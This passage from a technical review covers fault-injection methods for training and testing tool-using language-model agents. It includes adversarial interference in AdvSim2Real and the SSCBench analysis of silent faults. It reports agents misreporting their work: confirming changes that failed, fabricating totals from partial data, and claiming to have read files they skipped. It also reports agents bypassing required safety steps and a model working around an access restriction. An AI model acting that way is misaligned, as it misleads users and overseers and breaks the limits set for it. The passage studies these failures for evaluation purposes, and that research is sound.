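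Dong and colleagues keep a task without faults only if it has a verifiable solution, and a task with faults only if it has a verifiable recovery. They give few details of how this filter works when they build the tasks. The next stage, which prepares examples for the agent to imitate, has a more concrete check:

1. Nine language models attempt the tasks with faults injected.
2. For each failed run, an analyzer model finds the first wrong step. The program has a snapshot of the environment from just before it.
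3. The program restores that snapshot and gives Qwen3-8B, the model in training, the history so far and a hint about how to recover.
4. Qwen3-8B continues from there, and the verifier checks the final result.
5. If the task succeeds, the run becomes a training example with the hint removed. Otherwise the program discards it.

In a second version, Qwen3-8B restarts the task with the hint. In a third, a simulated user turns the hint into a correction. Together with Qwen3-8B's own successful runs, these methods produced 54,000 examples.

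A success in step 4 proves that the task was still winnable from that point, but because of the hint, only in the weaker sense of "solvable". The hints do, however, describe common mistakes in a service rather than the upcoming faults. As with PAIRED's antagonist, a failure is much weaker evidence that the task was unwinnable.

#### Reinforcement learning without the filter

The final stage of Agent-Reflex uses reinforcement learning on 2,500 tasks from another project. The agent attempts each task eight times, and two of those attempts include injected faults. Dong and colleagues describe no recovery check for these faults.

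This could do some harm because training compares each attempt with the average of all eight. Suppose success scores 1 and failure 0, and the agent succeeds in all six attempts without faults but fails both attempts with faults. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. If the faults made success impossible in both failed attempts, training discourages whatever the agent did in them, including sensible retries.

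*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai et al., 2026) introduces NoisyAgent, a method that avoids this by comparing attempts with faults only with each other. Two failures then get a weight of zero and have no effect on training. But if one attempt happens to meet milder faults and succeeds, training credits the agent's actions for what may have been luck.

NoisyAgent also perturbs what the simulated user says, but it preserves the user's goal so that the task stays solvable. It describes no such safeguard for tool faults. However, it makes the noise harsher only when the success rate with noise is within five percentage points of the rate without it, and it adds noise to at most half the attempts. These rules indirectly limit unwinnable episodes. If a fraction *h* of the noisy attempts is unwinnable and the agent does as well on the rest as it does without noise, the gap between the two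 rates is *h* times the rate without noise. If that rate is 60%, the noise stops getting harsher once *h* reaches about 8%.

#### Results with and without a filter

Agent-Reflex raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tool-use benchmarks from 40.2 to 58.6, compared with 53.6 for the best competing 8-billion-parameter model. On AgentNoiseBench, which adds faults and confusing user messages to two benchmarks, the score rose from 12.3 to 29.1. These faults or messages threw the trained agent off course in 28.5% of attempts there, compared with 56.1% for the original model.

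NoisyAgent scored 25.9 on AgentNoiseBench, but its comparison with Agent-Reflex is uncertain. Dong and colleagues took that score from the NoisyAgent paper, where untrained Qwen3-8B averaged about 15 rather than 12.3. They also point out that NoisyAgent had trained on the same kinds of task as the test. Agent-Reflex scored higher on one half of the benchmark (45.9 against 37.6) and slightly lower on the other (12.3 against 14.2).

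None of these results measures the effect of the filter alone. Removing the examples of recovery from a wrong step lowered Agent-Reflex's two scores to 41.3 and 8.9, so verified recoveries are useful training material, but Dong and colleagues didn't train a version on unfiltered faults. NoisyAgent, which doesn't filter tool faults, beat the same training algorithm without noise by 1.25 to 7 points across six kinds of task and two model sizes. Training evidently still works with a moderate share of unwinnable episodes, though they probably waste some of it.

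### AdvSim2Real's two rewards

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) trains a small agent to fill in web forms. One language model simulates the web pages, and another judges whether the agent has completed the task. In the first stage of training, a third model learns to write tasks. In the second, an adversary learns to interfere with a page partway through.

The task writer earns the most for tasks that the agent solves half the time. If *p* is the share of successful attempts, the reward is

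*q*(*p*) = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing similar tasks. With six attempts, three successes earn 1, two or four earn 2/3, one or five earn 1/3, and none or six earn nothing. Like learnability, this reward peaks at one half and can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is just too hard, as Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge.

The adversary's reward depends on a comparison between two versions of the same run:

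1. The agent attempts each task several times without interference, and the program keeps tasks that it solves at least half the time.
2. The program records a new set of undisturbed runs and drops any task with no success among them.
3. It replays each recorded run up to a step that the adversary has chosen, applies the interference and lets the agent continue.
4. The adversary earns the share of previously successful runs that now fail, minus a penalty for repetition.

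For recorded run *i*, let *c*ᵢ be 1 if it originally succeeded, *b*ᵢ be 1 if the replay failed, and *v*ᵢ be 1 if the interference actually appeared on the page. Before the penalty, the reward is

Σ *c*ᵢ*b*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ.

If four of six runs originally succeeded and three of those four fail when replayed with interference, the adversary's reward is 0.75. The two runs that had already failed don't count. A hopeless task has no successful runs, so the adversary gets no reward for it. Rewarding every failure would also reward the adversary for the agent's own mistakes.

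#### Interference that nobody could withstand

The successful run shows only that the task could be solved without interference. If the interference removes the button that submits the form, every replay fails and the adversary earns the maximum reward. PAIRED avoids this by giving both agents the same environment.

Hashmi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't verify whether a task remains feasible. Their program checks that the interference appeared on the page, but not that the controls needed for the task are still there. In one recorded case, the simulated page responded to the agent's final click with a notice that the submission was blocked. In 13.4% of the test episodes where interference turned success into failure, the agent took the same actions as it had without interference, apart from its closing message. Some of these episodes may still have been winnable, but a change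 in the agent's actions on the page can't explain the failures.

The adversary can also earn a reward by chance. If the agent solves a task 70% of the time, a replay of a successful run may fail even when the interference has no effect. The adversary could then earn up to 0.3 on average for harmless interference, though probably less, because the replay keeps the successful start of the run.

One possible safeguard would be to give the adversary no reward when every replay fails. At least one success would show that the agent could withstand the interference. Like the rule for new tasks, this would discard some cases that are very hard but solvable.

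The agent's reward means it can learn something even from an episode it cannot complete. The agent earns 1 for success and normally −1 for failure, but a failure scores 0 if the agent avoided a specific action that the adversary was trying to provoke.

#### What the training achieved

The tests used 150 form-filling tasks.

| Condition | Success before training | Success after both stages |
|---|---|---|
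| No interference | 74.9% | 81.3% |
| Adversaries from training | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| A stronger adversary not used in training | 23.0% | 30.7% |

When Hashmi and colleagues tested the agent in a real browser without interference after the first stage, its success rate had risen from 25.6% to 44.4%. Skipping the first stage lowered the agent's final success rate without interference to 76.7%. Its success rate against the training adversaries fell less, to 57.0%. The task writer therefore seems to have improved the agent's general ability more than its resistance to interference.

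Rewarding tasks that the agent solves half the time didn't immediately produce such tasks. In the first recorded round of agent training, 178 of 300 groups had the same result on all six attempts, so the agent could learn nothing from them. If the agent had solved every task half the time, only about 3% of groups would have been uniform.

Both rewards also depend on the judge, which makes mistakes. It accepted runs that submitted totals of 10,102 and 8,862 when the right answer was 21,042. A single false success like these can make an impossible task look solvable and keep it from being discarded.

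### GRADUS: repairing a task instead of discarding it

Filters can also skew training when they judge every task correctly. Ping, Yang and colleagues (2026), who developed a training method called GRADUS, object that keeping only the tasks a model solves at the first attempt biases training toward easy behavior, and they call verification in such systems "a hidden curriculum selector". Suppose a program proposes equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, all solvable, and the model solves 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones at the first attempt. Easy tasks then make up 82% of the training set.

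The same objection applies to Agent-Reflex. Its pool of nine models makes it more likely that at least one will complete a hard task, but the training examples include only recoveries that Qwen3-8B managed with a hint.

GRADUS starts with an outline of what a task should teach and keeps it fixed while changing the task and its solution:

1. A language model turns the outline into a concrete task with a reference solution. A program runs the solution and returns any errors for correction.
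2. A second agent, which can't see the reference solution, tries the task several times in parallel. After a failure it gets feedback and can try again.
3. A program runs both solutions from the same starting state. If they produce the same outcome and comply with the environment's rules, GRADUS accepts the task.
4. If they disagree, a language model works out whether the task or the agent's attempt is at fault. GRADUS then revises the task or continues looking for a solution, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on repairs.

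In one airline example, the outline required the agent to discover that an uninsured economy booking becomes cancellable after an upgrade to business class. The concrete task also included another booking, which the reference solution treated as non-cancellable because the passenger had supposedly flown part of it. After feedback, the agent checked the flight's status and found that the airline had canceled it, so the booking was cancellable and the reference solution was wrong. A filter would have discarded the upgrade lesson because of this unrelated mistake.

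Repair preserved harder tasks. Medium-hard and hard tasks made up 41% of the tasks accepted in the first round, 75% of those recovered in the second, and 83% of those recovered in the third. With reinforcement learning added, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on GRADUS tasks improved from 59% to 89% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and from 47% to 83% on CAR-Bench, which tests an in-car assistant.

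Ping and colleagues compared GRADUS with three simpler methods without reinforcement learning, using the same task-writing model, 8-billion-parameter student and amount of data for each. GRADUS averaged 76% across the two benchmarks, and the best of the simpler methods averaged 59%. Repair accounts for only part of the difference, because GRADUS also steers its outlines toward situations that earlier tasks have missed.

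An experiment on τ²-Bench's telecom tasks separates the two better. Training on unverified GRADUS tasks raised the model's score from 38% to 65%. Parallel attempts raised it to 68%, feedback to 71% and task repair to 75%. Repair therefore added about four points, much less than the choice of what to teach, and each result had a standard deviation of two to four points.

A fault search could use the same approach as GRADUS, although GRADUS itself doesn't inject faults. If a tool fails three times in a row and the agent has only three attempts, the program could shorten the fault to two calls instead of discarding the episode. If two faults together block every route, it could remove one and test the task again. The repaired episode would often be close to the limit of what an agent can handle, and a filter that discards every failed candidate would lose it.

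## SSCBench: whether the agent could have noticed the fault

A verified recovery, which Agent-Reflex requires, proves that an agent can still solve an episode, but not that it had any reason to start recovering. An explicit error message provides that reason, but after a silent fault the agent needs other evidence that the result is wrong. Common sense is enough to detect ToolMaze's silent faults, but a false report of success can look perfectly normal.

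*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpreting a failure under a silent fault requires knowing what evidence the agent saw, and when. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The booking tool reports success, but the fault has blocked the change. In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed, then looks up the reservation and finds the old flight. In another, the agent looks up the reservation first, sees the old flight and still tells the customer that it has changed. Both runs have the same fault and the same false claim, but only the second run shows the agent ignoring evidence it already had.

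### In time, too late or never

The classification depends on the order of two events. One is the arrival of evidence, when the agent has seen enough to contradict the false result. The other is the first use, meaning the agent's first message, tool call or handover that depends on the affected fact. The evidence can arrive

- in time, before the first use;
- too late, after the first use; or
- never, if the run ends without it.

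The first use counts even if the agent gets the fact right, so the classification doesn't depend on whether the fault fooled the agent. A run "adopts" the fault if the agent treats the false result as true at any point.

Evidence that exposes a fault must come from a source at least as authoritative as the false result, concern the same item and request, and be unaffected by the fault. The agent must also be able to tell, using only what it already knows, that the evidence contradicts the false result. For example, a product page that lists the available options doesn't expose a wrong option on an order until the agent knows which product variant the order refers to.

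Before admitting a case, He and colleagues look for a sequence of permitted calls that would reveal the evidence before the first use. The sequence must start from the faulted conversation and use only information available to the agent. "Never" therefore means that the agent didn't see the evidence in that run, although it could have. The sequence doesn't have to complete the task, so it proves only that the agent could discover the fault.

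SSCBench tested five models on 120 airline and retail customer-service cases. A model faced a fault only on tasks it had already solved without one. The table covers each model's first run of each case, except for five runs in which the agent never used the affected fact.

| Fault | Runs | In time | Too late | Never | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trip's return date is too early | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
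| The payment type is wrong | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| A blocked update reports success | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |
| All | 531 | 396 (75%) | 76 (14%) | 59 (11%) | – |

The adoption count for ordered items is out of 58 because it leaves out control cases and runs with unclear outcomes.

With the first two faults, the evidence came in the same reply as the false value. The wrong return date conflicted with the date of the outbound flight, yet the agent adopted it in every run. These are the clearest failures in the study because the agent could have noticed the problem without making another call.

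Three reviewers independently labeled 120 runs this way, and a fourth settled their disagreements. The automatic classification of when evidence arrived matched the reviewers' labels in 66 of the 70 runs where it applied. General-purpose programs for diagnosing agent failures did much worse. One of the best found 93% of adoptions when evidence had arrived in time, but only 9% when it never arrived.

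### What happens to the failure rate

Agents adopted the false report of success in 101 of 141 runs, or 72%. In 57 of those 101 runs they never saw contrary evidence, and in 27 they saw it too late, so the 72% overstates how often they ignore such evidence. In another 57 runs they saw the evidence in time, and they adopted the false report in 17 of these, or 30%.

Dropping only the "never" runs gives 44 of 84, or 52%, but this would be unfair to careful agents because a permitted lookup would have revealed the fault in every case. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the evidence in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and adopted the fault every time, so dropping the "never" runs would remove all of its results.

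A tester should therefore drop a run only if no check could have revealed the fault. Here is an invented example with 100 runs.

| Situation | Runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted call could reveal the fault | 20 | 20 |
| A check was possible, but the agent used the result without making it | 30 | 30 |
| The agent saw the evidence in time | 50 | 10 |

The agent failed in 60% of all runs. That includes the 20 failures in the first row, where the fault was undetectable and no agent could have known there was anything to recover from. Without those runs, the agent failed in 40 out of 80, or 50%, which is the fair measure of how well it copes. The 20% failure rate in the last row measures only how often the agent disregards evidence it has seen.

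He and colleagues also deliberately created undetectable faults. In 56 pairs of runs, they compared the ordinary blocked update with a version in which the reservation record agreed with the false report. Adoption rose from 47 runs to all 56. A test made up of such faults would give every agent the same score, however careful the agent was.

Tool design also affects whether an agent can notice the fault. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

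It is debatable whether an agent should have to reread a reservation after the tool reports success. According to the tool's description, success means the change has gone through, and checking every update would add many calls. Requiring a check seems reasonable for a flight booking but less so for a minor note on a customer's file. A tester could settle this in advance by listing the actions an agent must verify.

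Scoring only the agent's final position would change the results again. When evidence of a blocked update arrived too late, the agent had already relied on the false report, but the evidence usually still changed its position. In 26 of these 27 runs, it no longer stood by the false claim at the end. The agent still stood by the claim in 14 of the 17 runs where it had adopted the fault despite timely evidence.

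### Three comparisons of explicit and silent faults

Three other 2026 studies found that agents handle silent faults worse than explicit ones, but none of them checked whether evidence of each silent fault was available to the agent. The studies are *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan), *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford) and *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues).

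| Study | Measure | No fault | Explicit fault | Silent fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Agent treats the result as a problem | 26.8% | 91.3% | 58.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Agent gives a wrong or unsupported answer as fact | – | 15.3% (permission denied) | 38.3% (partial data) |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent completes the task | 67.5% | 62.6% | 53.4% |

Kraishan ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, for a total of 1,920 trials. The explicit faults were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters. A silent fault changed a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Agents reported problems with 26.8% of correct results. If they would have flagged the same share of faulty results without noticing the fault, they noticed about 44% of the remaining silent faults and 88% of the remaining explicit ones.

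Each fault occurred once and left the stored data intact, so repeating a lookup would normally have returned the right value. But Kraishan didn't check whether anything the agent had already seen contradicted the false value. The judge also based its verdict on what the agent said next, often before a second lookup could have exposed the error. So in some of the misses, the agent may have had no reason yet to doubt the value. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference for the two models that received it.

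Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks using real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault, giving 2,100 faulted runs. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue "across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct answer was $48,750. To test whether the content of the reply caused such errors, the researchers injected different replies at the same point. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data and 16.0% of runs with an explicit denial.

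Repeating the call didn't help in this study, because the data came back incomplete every time. Each task had an alternative route to the answer, but a shortened table may give an agent no reason to look for it. "Fabrication" is a harsh term when the agent has added up every row the tool returned. An instruction never to invent data lowered the fabrication rate across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't reduce it for partial data, presumably because the agents didn't realize anything was missing.

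The 38.3% figure also includes runs in which the fault had no effect. In 17 of the 324 runs assigned partial data, the fault never fired, and in another 84 it changed nothing. If all 124 fabricated answers came from the other 223 runs, the rate there was 56%. Including runs where the fault changed nothing can therefore make agents look more careful than they are, whereas including undetectable faults makes them look less careful.

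Hu and colleagues covered 382 professional tasks, from hospital triage to property valuation, and tested how nine models handled faults. A language model simulated each workplace and introduced two fault events per task, each lasting two rounds of tool calls. Explicit faults lowered the average completion rate by 4.9 percentage points and silent ones by 14.1. Every fault was temporary, so an agent that kept repeating its tool calls would eventually get good data.

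In one valuation task, a tool returned records for only 2 of a building's 15 apartments, while another tool correctly gave the total as 15. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the mismatch, repeated the request and received all the records. Kimi K2.5 also repeated the request, but the fault lasted two rounds and was still active, so it got the same two records. It assumed that the other apartments were similar and wrongly concluded that the property met its loan conditions. Kimi was less lucky than Claude, but this counts as a fair failure because it had seen the evidence of the fault in time.

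Other silent faults in the same benchmark include out-of-date values, which may not conflict with anything else the agent can see. Hu and colleagues verified solvability only for the tasks without faults, and the simulator generated the faults during each run. A tester would have to read the transcripts to find out which faults an agent could have noticed.

At least for small tasks, one can check in advance whether an agent could notice a fault. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted what data-analysis tools returned but left the source tables unchanged. For 119 tasks, they used a script to confirm that the corruption changed the answer and that the agent could recover the true answer from the raw data. This guarantee covers only a single corrupted reply, because when they corrupted replies repeatedly, an agent's check could also return false data.

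Another approach is to use questions the model can already answer. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models plausible but false search results. The models repeated the false answer 68.0% of the time overall, and 56.4% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching. The second figure is fairer because the models had some reason to doubt the result. Even so, trusting a search engine over memory is often sensible, especially for facts that change.

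### When real tools fail undetectably

One objection to removing undetectable faults is that real tools have them. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 silent failures across 15 scientific tools, most often missing data. Of these, 52 were in the tool's programming interface and 25 were in the code connecting that interface to the agent. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures.

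An agent might have noticed some of these silent failures by comparing sources. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) gives a clearer example of a fault the agent could not detect. An archive held 4,772 documents matching a search, but the tool returned only 20, and its output began with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent couldn't see the database or the code that imposed the limit, so it had no way to learn about the other 4,752.

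Undetectable faults belong in an estimate of the whole system's risk. Suppose 2% of tasks meet an undetectable fault and 8% meet a detectable one, and the agent misses half of the detectable ones. Then 6% of tasks end with a false result. An agent that caught every detectable fault would reduce that to 2%, and any further improvement would have to come from the tools. Training the agent on undetectable faults wouldn't help it find the right answer, because they cause irreducible regret, a loss that no agent could avoid with the information it has.

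As in the Two Generals proof, an agent that can't tell a faulty run from a normal one will behave the same way in both. Saying "your flight has changed" would be wrong in the faulty run, and refusing to confirm the change would be wrong in the normal one. But "the booking system reported success, and I haven't checked the reservation" is true in both. So even when an agent can't detect a fault, a tester can judge whether it presents an unverified result as certain.

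Jeffries allowed agents to say that the search returned 20 documents, but not that the archive held only 20. With the misleading output, agents overclaimed in 62% of the cases about result totals, so in the other 38% they gave an acceptable answer without knowing about the limit. When the output included the true total, overclaiming fell to zero. In another group of cases, the output falsely indicated that the tool had searched the full text of a document, and agents overclaimed every time. Agents are harder to blame for those errors because the output explicitly supported the false claim.

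Testers can measure overclaiming without injecting faults. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Their own transcripts contained all the evidence they needed to notice it.

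Coding agents make a related mistake when they treat a limited check as proof that a program works. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found this mistake in 56 of 235 claims that overstated success. In one, an agent said a program would start without hanging, although its test hadn't used the program's actual services.

An automated judge may not catch such claims. Jeffries showed three verifier models the tool's misleading output and the answer that the archive contained exactly 20 documents, and all three accepted the answer. Even if the output had been accurate, it wouldn't have supported that answer, because a search can find 20 documents in an archive that holds more. The grading rules should therefore state which claims the evidence supports. They should also penalize needless doubt about results the agent has verified, or an agent could pass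 by hedging everything.

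## A bounded fault search worked through for one agent task

Suppose an agent must pay a €1,000 invoice from a dollar account. It gets the exchange rate from tool A or tool B, pays through tool C, and may make at most 12 tool calls. The task and its success rates are invented. A working tool needs one call, and a broken tool returns a clear error message, except in the silent faults discussed later.

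### Which outages leave a route

The agent can complete the task by using tool A then tool C, or tool B then tool C. Each of the three tools either works or is permanently down, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of outages.

| Tools permanently down | Routes left |
|---|---|
| None | A then C, B then C |
| A | B then C |
| B | A then C |
| C | None |
| A and B | None |
| A and C | None |
| B and C | None |
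| A, B and C | None |

Five of the eight are breaking sets. Each includes either C or both A and B, so two rules exclude them all: C never goes down for good, and A and B never go down together.

Capping the number of outages keeps the task solvable only if the cap is zero, which tests nothing. With a cap of one, the adversary can take down C and make the task impossible. Random outages can also make the task impossible. If each tool were down 20% of the time, independently of the others, 23% of episodes would be unsolvable, and C would be down in most of those.

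The tester can either exempt C from permanent faults or add an alternative to it. Exempting C is simpler, but the search then never covers a permanent payment outage. Testing that outage requires separate, labeled episodes in which the agent passes by stopping, as in ToolMaze. Adding a second payment tool, D, gives four routes and 16 possible sets of outages, nine of which leave at least one route working. A budget of one outage now keeps every episode solvable but permits only five of those nine sets. Allowing at most one outage among the rate tools and at most one among the payment tools permits all nine and no others.

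In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues added five alternatives of this kind to the agent's original 16 tools in a simulated shop, such as a product search by name instead of by number. All five only look things up, so using one after another does no harm. A second payment tool is riskier, because an agent that gets a timeout from C and then pays through D may pay twice.

For larger tasks, a program can do the checking. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a router that treats tools as points in a graph. When a tool fails, the router gives its connections infinite weight and recalculates the lowest-weight path to the goal. In one example, the payment service Stripe and an email tool fail together. The router switches to Razorpay, another payment service, and to text messages, which raises the path's total weight from 4 to 6. If no path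 is left, the router passes the problem to a language model.

A tester could run the same calculation before an episode starts and reject any schedule that leaves no path. Bholani's travel-booking example has eight tools, so there are 256 combinations of working and broken tools, few enough to check them all. Thirty tools would give about a billion combinations, so a tester would have to check each schedule as the adversary proposes it, much as FoundationDB's simulator checks each kill. The calculation only covers outages, so it doesn't detect wrong results or show whether the agent has enough calls left.

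### How long a temporary fault may last

C can still fail temporarily. Suppose A is permanently down and C fails the first *d* times the agent calls it. An agent that starts with A makes one failed call to A, one call to B, *d* failed calls to C and one successful call to C, which is 3 + *d* calls. With 12 calls available, *d* can be at most 9.

If *d* is 10, an agent that knows A is down can skip it and finish with its twelfth call, so the episode is winnable, but only in the weaker sense. An agent that doesn't know this might start with B and win by luck, but it would lose if B were the broken tool. If *d* is 9 or less, one policy can handle both cases.

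A limit of 9 also assumes that the agent never makes an extra call, even a sensible one.

| What the agent does | Calls needed | Largest *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to B after one error from A | 3 + *d* | 9 |
| Retries A once before switching | 4 + *d* | 8 |
| Switches at once, but checks after each failed payment whether the money has gone | 3 + 2*d* | 4 |
| Retries A once and checks each failed payment | 4 + 2*d* | 4 |

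Retrying A is reasonable, because an error message doesn't always reveal whether a fault is permanent. Chen and colleagues instruct the agent in its prompt to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. In up to 22.2% of Kraishan's trials, the agent called the same tool at least three times in a row after a fault.

Checking the payment matters if a call can fail after the money has left the account. Chen and colleagues don't simulate this case. A tester who includes it has to provide a working tool for looking up payments and should lower the limit on *d* to 4. With *d* between 5 and 9, only an agent that skips some of these checks could finish in time, and the test would reward it for risking a double payment.

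### Which outage the adversary picks

Suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time when every tool works, 90% when B is down, and 40% when A is down, perhaps because it keeps calling A instead of looking for another source. It never succeeds under the other five sets. The adversary's choice depends on how the search scores each set.

| Tools down | Agent's success rate | Reward for failure | Regret, perfect solver | Regret, solver that knows only A | Learnability |
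|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Any other set | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary rewarded for every failure picks one of the five unwinnable sets. If it is instead rewarded for regret measured against a perfect reference solver, it picks the loss of A, which is the agent's real weakness.

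The two scores differ only on the unwinnable sets. Once the tester's rules exclude those sets, an adversary rewarded for failure also picks the loss of A. So a tester who can write down the limits for a task like this one doesn't need regret to keep the search fair.

The choice of solver matters more when the tester has to rely on regret. Suppose the solver can use only tool A. It fails whenever A is down, so the estimated regret there is 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. The adversary therefore picks the loss of B, and the search reports a minor weakness while missing the serious one.

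True regret can't be negative, so the −0.40 is a sign that the solver is too weak. The agent has won episodes that the solver lost, and each win proves that a route exists. The tester can use the best run by either of them as the reference, much as Flexible PAIRED uses whichever agent did better. In five attempts with A down, the agent has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and one success is enough to restore the regret to 0.60.

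This correction fails if the agent never succeeds with A down. The agent and the weak solver then both score zero, so the loss of A looks the same as an unwinnable set. With a perfect solver, the loss of A would have a regret of 1, but its learnability would still be 0. A search guided by regret would then pick the loss of A, while one guided by learnability would pick the loss of B.

Regret is the better guide for testing in this case, because a tester wants to find winnable episodes that the agent always loses. In training, it would help to make such an episode easier, for instance by naming B in A's error message, until the agent sometimes succeeds.

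All these scores depend on success rates estimated from a limited number of runs. When Kraishan ran a task twice without faults, the final states matched only 63.3% of the time. Removing a tool clearly reduced recovery, to 39.9%, but the effects of timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted data were no larger than the variation between runs. An adversary scored on only one run per set of outages would often be rewarded for chance variation.

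### One exchange rate silently wrong

Suppose every tool responds, but either A or B returns a wrong rate. The silent faults in Bench2Robust include numbers shifted by 10–25%. If the true rate is $1.10 per euro, a 10% increase makes it $1.21, and the agent pays $1,210 instead of $1,100. An agent that calls both sources can tell that they disagree, but not which is wrong.

If the agent always trusts A, the adversary can learn to corrupt A every time. By choosing a source at random, the agent can guarantee a success rate of 0.5, but no higher. A solver that knows which source is wrong always succeeds, so the agent has an irreducible regret of 0.5.

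With the success rates above, a search guided by regret would still start with the loss of A, which has a regret of 0.60. Once the agent succeeded more than half the time with that fault, the wrong rate would have the highest regret, and the search would stay on it even though the agent had nothing left to learn from it. A search guided by learnability would start with the wrong rate, because guessing gives it a learnability of 0.25, just above the 0.24 for the loss of A.

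Scoring only the payment also gives the agent no reason to compare the sources. An agent that reads only one, chosen at random, succeeds just as often as one that compares both, and it makes one fewer call.

A third source makes the episode fair if at most one source is wrong, because the agent can go with the two that agree. But if an outage removes one of the correct sources, the remaining two disagree and the agent can't tell which is right. To handle *s* wrong sources and *o* outages, the agent needs 2*s* + *o* + 1 sources, so that the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones even if the wrong ones all agree. One wrong source and one outage therefore require four sources. The sources also have to be independent, because three services that copy their rates from the same bank would all repeat its mistake. Real sources differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, so the tester should state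 how large a difference counts as a conflict.

The tester could instead keep two sources and give credit for reporting the conflict without paying. The agent can then succeed with the same policy whichever source is wrong. It calls both, pays if they agree, and reports both rates if they don't. It has to compare them before it pays because, in He and colleagues' terms, contrary evidence that arrives after the payment is too late. The credit should apply only when the sources really conflict, or an agent that never pays could earn it every time.

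This version also needs a limit on combined faults. If A is down and B is silently wrong, the agent sees one plausible rate and has no evidence against it. The tester can exclude that combination, or require the agent only to disclose that it used a single unconfirmed rate.

Agents can get better at this kind of checking. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared an agent's work with what the tools had returned and sent the agent corrections instead of blocking it. Across all the faults in their study, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct recoveries rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

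### Only permitted routes count

Suppose company rules require the agent to check the payee with a fraud-screening tool, S, before every payment. Both routes now include S, so the permanent loss of S is a breaking set. But C may still accept a payment without the check.

If the reference solver skips the check and pays, its score of 1 seems to show that the episode is winnable. An agent that correctly stops scores 0, so the regret is 1, the highest possible. The adversary would then search for these episodes, and training on them would teach the agent to skip the check.

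Agents do take such shortcuts. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models tasks that required a protective step, such as backing up a file before changing it or scanning a document before uploading it. Agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of 249 runs when the researchers made the protective tool fail, and in 9 of 247 runs when faults were placed at random. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent completed the task, so a test that checked only the result would have counted those 39 as successful recoveries.

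A run without faults isn't always a valid reference solution. Agents acted without the required protection in 84 of the 251 runs where every tool worked. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes its model Claude working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. A fault search should not count that kind of workaround as a valid route.

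A permitted route can use different tools from the original. If the backup service fails, Ma and colleagues accept another copying tool, provided the agent copies the file before changing it. Copying it after the change uses the same tools but saves the wrong version, so the tester should write down what must be true before each sensitive action rather than a fixed sequence of calls.

Enforcing those conditions in the environment is safer than looking for violations afterward. In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues added a gate that blocked any action whose conditions the agent hadn't met. They recorded 97 violations without the gate and none in the 576 runs with it. Under faults, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the gate only blocked actions, and 21 of 33 when it also returned instructions for recovering. The agent had the same recovery tools in both cases, so in many of the failures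 without instructions, it probably didn't find a permitted route that existed.

### Episodes that nobody has won

After these checks, some episodes may remain that neither the agent nor the solver has won, even though they seem winnable from the list of routes. Runs vary so much that one failed replay is only weak evidence that an episode is unwinnable. A solver that wins an episode 40% of the time has an 8% chance of failing five times in a row and a 0.6% chance of failing ten.

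It is better to report these unproven episodes separately. Counting them as agent failures could blame the agent for impossible tasks, and deleting them could remove the hardest winnable ones, as Ping and colleagues warn about filters in training. Suppose the agent wins 49 of 100 episodes, the solver wins another 21, the list of routes shows that 10 are unwinnable, and 20 remain unproven. The agent's success rate on winnable episodes is then between 54% (49 of 90, if all 20 are winnable) and 70% (49 of 70, if none are). The tester can publish that range and narrow it by reviewing the 20.

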